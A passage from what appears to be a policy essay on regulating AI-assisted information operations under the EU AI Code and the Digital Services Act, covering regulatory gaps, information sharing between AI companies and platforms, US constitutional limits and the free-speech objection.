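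A careful operator can run an information operation without triggering most of the duties that apply to model providers and platforms. Suppose the operator uses AI agents built on an open-weight model that is well behind the frontier, so its provider never had to assess systemic risks. The agents post on a forum with 5 million EU users, too few for Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act to apply, and then move promising contacts to private messages. No provider or platform has to assess any stage of the operation, although the operator may be breaking criminal or election law.

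Even where both sets of duties apply, each company sees only part of the activity. The model's provider sees someone asking for hundreds of comments about a bank but may not know where they are posted. The platform sees thousands of accounts discussing the bank but not who wrote the posts. Neither observation proves much alone, since a marketing firm might ask for the same comments and the accounts might belong to customers who are really worried. The Code encourages signatories to cooperate with companies that build on their models, but this doesn't cover a platform where strangers post the output.

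AI companies already share some findings with platforms voluntarily. Schroeder and colleagues propose an observatory that would gather evidence of AI influence from many sources. More narrowly, when an AI company closes an account for running an information operation, the law could require it to send the affected platforms any technical details that would help them find the fake accounts. This requirement would have to cover only information operations and only the details platforms need. Otherwise, it could lead companies to pass on people's private conversations.

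The United States has no equivalent of Articles 34 and 35, so companies there mostly decide how to divide the work. A state that wanted to cover information operations would probably have to either extend frontier developers' duties to them or regulate platforms, and it would face a constitutional challenge either way.

### The free-speech objection

Many people think governments should stay out of this area altogether. Candidates, charities and newspapers try to persuade people every day, and a law against the "distortion" of beliefs needs someone to decide which beliefs are distorted. A government could use that power against its critics. The objection also has legal force in the United States, where a federal judge in October 2024 blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The dispute has also become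 diplomatic. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country and accused him of pressing American platforms to censor.

One answer is to regulate concealment and coordination rather than opinions. Suppose a charity uses AI to write 10,000 letters against a new motorway and signs them with its own name. A construction company uses the same model to invent 10,000 residents who support the motorway and state only true facts about it. A rule against false content would not cover the company, but a rule against fake identities would, without restricting the charity. Officials could enforce that rule without taking a position on the motorway.

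Anonymity complicates this answer because dissidents and whistleblowers often need false names. But a rule could protect a person who uses a false name and still cover one who pretends to be 10,000 people.

The EU's rules only partly follow this approach. The Code's definition includes persuasion as well as deception, so read broadly, it could cover an honest argument that is very effective. The word "strategic" doesn't narrow it much, since most political campaigns are strategic. But the duties are milder than a ban. A provider has to assess the risk and keep it acceptable, and the DSA doesn't order platforms to delete every lawful falsehood.

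A platform that fears a fine may still remove lawful posts to be safe, and a chatbot's provider may make it refuse political questions. EU law does treat such restrictions on speech as a harm. Article 34, which covers elections, also requires platforms to assess negative effects on freedom of expression. The Code includes freedom of expression and information among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list their risks. If a provider's model refused to discuss an election with 10 million people, the provider would have reduced one risk on that list by increasing another.
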